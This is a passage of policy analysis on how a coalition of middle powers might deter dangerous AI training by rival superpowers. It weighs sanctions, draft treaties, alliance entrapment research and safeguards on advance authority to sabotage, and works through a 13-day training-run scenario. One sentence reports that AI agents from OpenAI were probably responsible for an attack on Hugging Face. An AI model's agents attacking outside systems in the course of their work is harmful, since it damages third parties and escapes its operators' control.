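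Members would restrict AI-related trade with countries outside the agreement. If one of those countries moved on to more dangerous research, they would respond with targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would tie each penalty to a red line, and all members would apply it together. Outsiders would know in advance which penalty each step would bring, and they would have to spread any retaliation across the whole group. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

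For sanctions, this amounts to an automatic trigger, but somebody still has to decide whether a country has crossed a line, and the proposal's summary does not name a body to do this. It suggests combining the penalties with a verification system such as Articles IV to IX of MIRI's agreement, which provide for limits on training, monitoring of chips and restrictions on research. MIRI's rules on the council, inspections and disputes are in other articles. Those rules would put the United States and China in charge, which would make no sense in a coalition formed to restrain them.

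The middle powers would need a procedure of their own. They could have permanent staff make the finding, as the oil-importing countries did in 1974. Those staff received figures from oil companies and member governments. But a middle-power coalition would be judging countries that had refused monitoring, probably with weaker intelligence than either superpower has. Without an agreed finding, the members would struggle to act together, because each government would decide for itself whether the line had been crossed, and those with the most trade to lose would have the most reason to doubt it.

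One critic objected that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make leaving early attractive, and that China could do the same by its own methods. One of the drafters conceded the point and said they had not had time to address it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought that in the end members would need a deep conviction that superintelligence threatened their survival or independence, because countries with weaker motives could be easily persuaded to leave.

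The penalties alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The remaining members would have to impose them while under the same American or Chinese pressure, and each departure would leave fewer countries to share the burden. The group might hold together better if its members believed in its purpose, though a treaty can't require that belief.

The same critic thought that a superpower expecting superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses to build it first. The drafter largely agreed, and said this was why the proposal included self-defence. Sanctions might at least slow the superpowers' projects and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. The later the proposal starts, therefore, the more it relies on the threat of force rather than on sanctions.

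Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the proposal admirably honest about what it would take to influence the superpowers, and thinks it is impossible to sell for that reason. He thinks it gives members no graceful way to back out and large rewards for defecting. He also argues that middle powers are already overstretched and would be using scarce leverage for a global cause instead of their own interests, in some cases against an ally. He accepts that countries with important positions in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks using it would be economic suicide. The drafters might answer that losing to superintelligence would be worse. That would persuade only governments that already share their view of the danger, and Leicht argues that few governments do.

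### Leaving the decision to each state

MAIM has no council and requires no shared finding, so any state with the means can act whenever its own leaders are alarmed enough. MIRI's agreement is close to this rule, although a MIRI essay had criticised MAIM. The agreement adds a numerical red line, a list of milder steps to try first, a public statement and a review. The red line is probably the most valuable addition, because a government can tell whether it is about to cross 10²⁴ operations but can't easily tell what would alarm its rivals. The review would add little in a dispute between the United States and China, because each can block the result.

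Another proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, extends MAIM and borrows from earlier plans for central international control. Its thresholds are deliberately ambiguous, so a coalition could end up arguing about their meaning during a crisis. The middle-powers proposal instead announces its red lines in advance. Its penalties need clear lines because members can't start an embargo together unless they can all recognise the condition for it.

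### What governments had agreed by October 2026

Governments had agreed to much less than any of these drafts would require. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A Chinese statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange was due by November.

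The channel could still help with attribution. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. If a similar attack crossed a border, the government whose company had caused it could tell the other side before anyone mistook the attack for a deliberate act. This depends on the government finding out quickly and being willing to admit it. A state hiding a forbidden training run would have no reason to use the channel.

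MIRI, too, suggests secure contacts between senior officials as an early step toward its agreement. The two countries would next disclose information about their most capable systems and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits that each could verify only after that. When the agreement appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

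A wider group of countries has discussed military AI at a series of summits called REAIM. More than 50 countries endorsed the first summit document in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the second in 2024. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements for the third in February. The United States and China both supported the first document, the United States but not China supported the second, and neither supported the third. RSIS doesn't conclude that the process has lost its relevance, since middle powers started it. But the documents are about how armed forces can use AI responsibly, and endorsing them gives no country a right to stop another's project.

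None of these commitments authorises joint coercion. A coalition that wanted international authority for sanctions or strikes would still have to ask the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action against themselves. If it attacked without that authority, it would have to argue that a training run justified self-defence.

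## Whether acting on prior authority draws allies into unwanted conflict

The draft AI treaties would let any party attack a forbidden project without asking the others, and Eisenhower gave his commanders a similar freedom with nuclear weapons. The usual objection to such advance authority is that it drags allies into wars they did not choose. The argument has four steps:

1. Warning is too short for governments to deliberate.
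2. Members therefore authorise action in advance.
3. Whoever holds the authority uses it on facts the other members have not seen.
4. The target retaliates against all of them.

Only some training runs leave the allies too little warning to deliberate. With the lags assumed earlier, the five allies have 51 days to deliberate about a 145-day run and none for a 13-day run. Even for the short run, advance authority is justified only if members would rather risk a mistaken attack than let the run finish.

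Acting on facts that others have not seen matters if those others would have decided differently. Suppose one of the five allies decides for all, with the 80 per cent accuracy and the 10 real alerts in 100 assumed earlier. The deciding ally then attacks 26 projects, 18 of them harmless. A majority of the five would have opposed an attack on a harmless project whenever at most one of the other four misread it too:

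90 × 0.2 × (0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³) ≈ 15

The majority would have refused about 15 of the 26 attacks. If all five rely on the same report, it would have refused none of them. The attacks would be just as wrong, but delegating authority would not be to blame.

The last step holds only if the target treats the members as one enemy. The target might instead retaliate only against the member that attacked, hoping the others will leave the coalition, or against whichever members are within reach. In June 2025 Iran answered American air strikes by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, which had taken no part in the strikes. Governments that host an ally's forces or equipment are therefore the most exposed to retaliation for a decision they did not make.

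### Firm promises and reckless allies

A government can reduce its risk of being drawn into an ally's conflict by promising less, but then its allies may do the same. Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) is the standard account of this trade-off. Strong support for an ally reduces the risk of abandonment, because the ally has less reason to look elsewhere, but it may also encourage the ally to take chances. Weak support restrains the ally but also makes it doubt the alliance. The choice is tied to how firm or conciliatory the government is towards the opponent. Snyder illustrates the problem with the European alliances of 1904 to 1914.

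Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, gave the best-known argument for binding oneself in advance. A threat that would hurt the state carrying it out is hard to believe, so it becomes more credible if that state has left itself no choice. His example in *Arms and Influence* (1966) was the American garrison in West Berlin, which could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but whose destruction would have made it almost impossible for Washington to stay out of the war. On this view, a coalition whose sabotage starts automatically deters better than one whose members must first meet to decide.

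Schelling also thought visible loopholes weaken a threat, and gave the example of Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast. Brett Benson's *Constructing International Security* defends the loophole. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held Quemoy when Communist China began shelling it in 1954. The United States then signed a treaty to defend Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores and any other territories both governments might agree on. Secret notes let Washington decide whether to help, while Eisenhower and Dulles publicly discussed using nuclear weapons. They wanted Mao to fear American intervention and Chiang to doubt it, because Chiang could easily have provoked a war from islands where outsiders could hardly tell who had fired first.

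Economists call this problem moral hazard, which means that someone protected from the consequences of a risk takes more of it. Benson counts 259 alliances between 1816 and 2000 that aimed to deter threats to a member. Of these, 74 promised help whatever happened, 139 promised it if an outsider started the fighting, and 46 left members free to decide. He argues that defenders prefer conditional or ambiguous promises when they are powerful, when their aims differ from the ally's, or when they can't easily see who is to blame.

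In an AI coalition, the main worry would be an ally with its own cyber force or bombers. Suppose a dangerous project would do that ally 100 units of harm, and retaliation for destroying the project would do 40. If the ally bears the retaliation alone, striking is in its interest when it thinks the project is more than 40 per cent likely to be dangerous. If the retaliation falls equally on five members, the ally's share is 8 units, and striking is in its interest at any probability above 8 per cent.

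Whether that is reckless depends on whom the project threatens. If it threatens only the attacker, the other four face retaliation for an attack that doesn't protect them, and 40 per cent is the right threshold for the group. But if the project would do 100 units of harm to each of the five, the group would lose 500, and the right threshold is 8 per cent (40 ÷ 500). An ally that had to bear the retaliation alone would then wait too long. People who think superintelligence threatens everyone therefore have a good reason to share the risk of retaliation, while governments that see it mainly as a contest between two rivals have good reason to refuse.

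### Which treaties made conflict more likely

Benson tested the effect of different promises in an earlier article, *Unpacking Alliances* (2011). He sorted 319 commitments from 1816 to 2000 by purpose and by what obliges a member to help. He then used about 172,000 yearly observations of pairs of states to see when one started a militarised dispute with the other. Without an alliance, the estimated chance of this was 0.63 per cent a year.

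| What members promise | Change in the chance of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Support in any war, whoever starts it (Germany and Italy, 1939) | A member is 249% more likely to start one |
| Force to back a specific demand (Britain and France against the Netherlands, 1832) | No clear effect |
| Defence against a threat, with pre-emption allowed (Britain and Poland, 1939) | A member is 25% more likely to be the target |
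| Defence only if an outsider attacks | A member is 18% less likely to be the target |
| Defence that members may decide to withhold (United States and Taiwan, 1954) | No clear effect |

The draft AI treaties most resemble the British-Polish pact, because they let members use force against a project that is only about to start. Schelling offered a reason why such pacts might attract attacks. An opponent who expects to be hit first has more incentive to do what the pact forbids, and to do it sooner. A rival that expected sabotage at the first alarm might likewise rush its training run.

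A coalition could instead tell the rival to stop a particular run by a particular hour, and promise to act only if it refuses. Britain and France made a similar demand in 1832, when they told the Dutch to leave Belgian territory. The rival could avoid an attack by complying, and the allies would have approved one demand rather than given general permission to act. Benson found only one dispute started by a state with such an agreement. However, there were just 19 of these agreements and most ended quickly, so they produced only 35 of his observations, which is too few to call them safe.

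The figures also make it hard to separate cause from effect. Britain signed its pact with Poland a week before Germany invaded, when war was already likely. If governments make their strongest promises in the worst situations, the promises will look more dangerous than they are. Benson accepts that this kind of selection may distort his results.

### How often allies drew the United States into conflict

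Michael Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015) examines whether alliances have drawn the United States into conflict. The country has signed defence pacts with more than 60 states since the Second World War. Of the 188 militarised disputes in which it took part between 1948 and 2010, Beckley found signs that an alliance had drawn it into 18, which belonged to five episodes: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these episodes, he argues, the United States had other reasons to act, or it limited its support, or allies held it back.

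He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which the United States broke a commitment, restrained an ally, or both. In his view, American leaders mostly entrapped themselves by defining the national interest too broadly.

Tongfi Kim explained in *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011) why such cases should be rare. He distinguishes entanglement, in which an alliance obliges a state to fight, from entrapment, in which an ally's aggressive behaviour draws it into a conflict. Strong states foresee the danger and write escape clauses into their treaties. American pacts with the Philippines, South Korea and Japan require action only in accordance with constitutional processes, which lets Washington choose its response. But *Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026), by Public International Law & Policy Group and White &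 Case, advises against such wording for Ukraine because it could delay help or undermine the guarantee altogether.

In *Article Review 52* (2016), her review of Beckley's study, Jennifer Lind argues that he defines entanglement too narrowly. American officials said they had to fight in Vietnam to keep the trust of Japan and NATO. Beckley doesn't count this as entanglement, because the NATO allies wanted the United States to stay out. Lind replies that fear for an alliance's credibility is one way alliances lead states into war.

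Lind also objects that Beckley closely examined only the 18 suspicious disputes out of 188. The other 170 include the Korean War, in which American officials worried about how Japan and Western Europe would see a retreat. Lind adds the Berlin and Cuban missile crises, in which similar fears were prominent. The count of disputes can also mislead, because the 18 are only about 10 per cent of the total but include Vietnam. However, Lind points out that the data omit every war that an ally fought without the United States. Including those might have strengthened Beckley's case.

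Selection bias is a more serious problem for applying these findings to AI. States avoid the commitments most likely to entrap them, so the record contains few such commitments to study. For example, the United States never firmly promised to defend Quemoy, so we can't know whether such a promise would have led to war with China. Entrapment may be rare because governments have refused to give up their freedom to decide, as advance authority would require.

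Tudor Onea, in *How to entrap your protector* (2024), thinks informal arrangements with no clear limit on support are especially dangerous, and that sceptics of entrapment have missed this by studying formal treaties. His main case is the crisis of 1853, when Russia demanded what amounted to a protectorate over the Ottoman Empire. Britain had no treaty that clearly limited its support for the Ottomans. Onea argues that they deliberately risked defeat and worked to sway British public opinion until Britain fought for interests it had considered secondary. The Crimean War that followed killed 750,000 people in battle. One case can't establish how common such entrapment is, but it suggests that a coalition takes a risk if it leaves its obligations vague.

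Strong allies can also draw weak ones into wars. Onea calls this reverse entrapment and gives Kosovo as an example, though Beckley lists the same war as a possible case of allies drawing in the United States. Reverse entrapment would be more relevant to most members of an AI coalition. Kim describes how Japan in the late 1950s feared that American bases would involve it in a war with the Soviet Union or China, while its treaty with the United States gave it no say over what American forces did.

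Weaker allies have ways to restrain a stronger one. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) examines South Korea's conduct in three crises between the United States and North Korea (1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18). It argues that South Korea consulted Washington, sought support from other countries and offered inducements to North Korea, while taking care to look loyal. All these methods take weeks or months. If an ally is allowed to sabotage a data centre on its own authority within hours, the others may hear of it only afterwards.

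The low figures from Beckley and Kim are therefore much less reassuring about advance authority than about alliances in general, because American leaders usually had time to decide and treaties that let them refuse.

### Two promises that governments did not keep

Governments can also escape a commitment after making it. Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant was probably the most ambitious automatic trigger of its time. It treated a member that went to war in breach of the Covenant as having committed an act of war against all the other members, which promised to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. The Covenant did not specify who would decide whether a breach had happened.

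The United States never joined the League, so members feared that a blockade would bring them into conflict with American shipping and that they would lose their trade to American companies. In October 1921 the League's Assembly adopted resolutions on how to apply the article. These left the wording of the trigger unchanged but let each member decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. The League's Council could give an opinion, recommend a date for sanctions and let some members delay them.

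Members still acted together under the reinterpreted article. Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and within four days the other Council members found it in breach of the Covenant. About fifty governments agreed to impose sanctions, but these started only on 18 November, 46 days after the invasion, and did not cover oil. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital the following May, and the League ended the sanctions in July. The delay and the lack of an oil embargo hurt Ethiopia, but Article 16 did not draw any member into war.

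In the second case, soldiers in Niger overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. Four days later the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) gave them a one-week deadline to restore him and said its response might include force. It immediately closed borders and froze financial dealings. Mali and Burkina Faso, whose military governments sympathised with the coup, said they would treat an intervention as a declaration of war on them. In Nigeria, the bloc's strongest member, the government faced opposition in the Senate to using force.

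The deadline passed on 6 August without an attack. ECOWAS ordered its standby force to prepare but never sent it in. The following February it lifted most of the sanctions, although Bazoum was still in detention. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso left the bloc in January 2025.

The ultimatum was not fully an automatic trigger, since it presented force only as a possibility. ECOWAS had used a threat successfully six years earlier, in January 2017, when its troops entered the Gambia after President Yahya Jammeh lost an election and refused to step down. He left within days. But the Gambia is tiny, almost surrounded by Senegal, and had no allies promising to fight for it. ECOWAS backed down when the target was larger and had allies, and an AI coalition would face the same situation with a nuclear-armed rival.

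In both failures, members abandoned the state they had promised to help. The oil-sharing countries likewise never used their 7 per cent trigger. These cases suggest that a trigger is at least as likely to lead to no action as to start an unwanted war, though there are too few of them to estimate either risk. In all three, governments could still hold back after the event. They would not have that chance if a commander already had authority to carry out sabotage. A coalition that delegates should therefore worry more about entrapment, while one that relies on governments to carry out an agreed response should worry more about abandonment.

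### What safeguards cost

A coalition can limit advance authority in several ways, and each costs it some time or makes its threat less believable.

| Safeguard | Time it costs | Effect on the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Advance authority only for reversible steps | None for those steps, an ordinary vote for the rest | Weak against a run already under way |
| Two members must both authorise action | Minutes or hours, if both are on call | The rival can put pressure on one of them |
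| A short window in which members can vote to stop | The length of the window | Small, because silence lets the action go ahead |
| Authority that expires | None until renewal | The rival can try to outlast it |
| Members may stay out but may not obstruct | None | The rival can see who is reluctant |

Limiting prior authority to reversible steps offers the most protection for the least delay. Members can undo a ban on chip exports in a day. Sabotage is harder to classify, because shutting down a data centre's cooling may only pause a run or may ruin the chips. A workable test would be whether the owner could resume normal operation within a day or so. Even a reversible step can provoke an irreversible response, since the rival may respond before it knows whether the damage is permanent.

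Two-key authorisation works best if one key belongs to a member that would suffer from retaliation, because that government has a strong reason to check the evidence. But it also has a reason to refuse when the evidence is good. On the earlier figures, even two impartial key-holders would fail to jointly approve action against 36 per cent of dangerous projects.

A reverse vote combines badly with two keys unless the coalition changes the count. If two of the five allies have authorised an attack, a majority of three against it needs every other member. Suppose each of these three has a 60 per cent chance of reaching a view within 12 hours and a 90 per cent chance within three days, and its view is right 80 per cent of the time. The window then has these effects:

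| Window | Objections needed | Mistaken attacks stopped | Justified attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | All three | 11% | 0.2% |
| 12 hours | Two of the three | 47% | 4% |
| 3 days | All three | 37% | 0.6% |
| 3 days | Two of the three | 81% | 9% |

Excluding the two key-holders from the vote, as the chemical weapons treaty excludes the accuser, therefore helps more than extending the window to three days, and it adds no delay. Doing both stops most mistaken attacks, but also about one in eleven justified ones.

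Expiry dates limit how far one decision can commit the allies. If the general authority must be renewed every year, a new government can reconsider what its predecessor signed. A separate limit of, say, seven days after each alarm keeps a single operation from growing into a campaign. The drawback is that a deadline can push allies to act before their authority lapses. The Europeans faced this pressure with the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, which they had to use before it expired. A commander whose authority is about to end may likewise launch a doubtful attack rather than lose the chance.

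Finally, members could have the right to keep their forces out of an operation while promising not to block it by, for instance, closing their airspace or networks. The Rio Treaty of 1947 between American states similarly separates individual from joint action. According to Public International Law & Policy Group and White & Case, each party takes immediate measures of its own and the parties then consult about joint ones. Such opt-outs help a government at home but give it little protection abroad. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes letting another state use one's territory to commit aggression, so a target could treat a passive member as an attacker. Frequent opt-outs could also damage trust. In a survey for Leppo's dissertation *Crafting Commitment*, South Koreans trusted an alliance less when the partner was unreliable and wanted less military integration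 with it.

### A 13-day run, hour by hour

Suppose the five allies, A to E, have adopted all these safeguards, with a 12-hour window and a rule that three objections stop an attack. The rival has allowed power meters at its declared sites. It now starts a forbidden run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 1.1 million chips, which would take about 316 hours. A's cyber unit, which D hosts, is ready to act, and both A and D hold keys.

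| Hour | What happens | Hours of training left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The run starts | 316 |
| 24 | The meter's day-long test indicates training, and the technical staff alert all five governments | 292 |
| 26 | Officials stop chip shipments under their standing authority. The coalition demands access for inspectors within 24 hours | 290 |
| 50 | The rival refuses and says that the site is serving customers | 266 |
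| 72 | The staff confirm the finding from other intelligence. A and D authorise sabotage of the cooling system | 244 |
| 84 | The window closes with objections from B and C. E has not decided. The cyber unit shuts down the cooling | 232 |
| 96 | The rival attacks the power grids of B and D | 232 (paused) |
| 120 | Engineers restore the cooling and resume from a saved copy | 232 |
| 192 | The seven-day authority expires, so another attack needs an ordinary vote | 160 |

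B is plainly entrapped, because it saw the evidence and objected, yet its cities still lost power. C could keep its staff out of the operation but could not stop it, and E's indecision counted as consent. If the rules had excluded A and D from the count, the objections of B and C would have been enough to stop the attack. That would have spared B, but whether it would have been a good thing depends on whether the run was dangerous, which stopping the attack would not have settled.

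The coalition gained very little by acting quickly. The sabotage delayed the run by 36 hours. When A and D turned their keys, 244 hours of training remained, so the allies could have spent three days on an ordinary vote and still had a week to act. E would probably have decided by then.

But the allies would not know how many hours remained. They could estimate the number of chips from the site's power consumption, but only the rival would know how long it meant to train. On so many chips, the run would pass the draft treaties' limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 38 minutes, long before the meter's test was complete. Members that think the danger begins at the limit would feel they were already late and press for immediate action. The allies could reduce this pressure by agreeing beforehand on the size of model they most want to prevent, and by having the technical staff calculate the earliest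 time the site could finish training one.

A training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 69 hours on 10,000 chips. If the alarm comes at hour 24 and the refusal at hour 50, a 12-hour window after the refusal leaves at most seven hours for sabotage before the run ends. Only authority granted in advance could work in that time. But developers have already trained models with 500 times as much computing, so few governments would risk war over a run of this size unless better training methods had made it far more dangerous than it is today. Without a meter, the alarm would probably come too late for either run.

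The allies could therefore authorize sabotage in advance only for cases in which a meter has triggered an alarm and the staff calculate that a dangerous model could be ready within three days. In all other cases, they would stop chip shipments at once, prepare the cyber unit and hold an ordinary vote on whether to use it.
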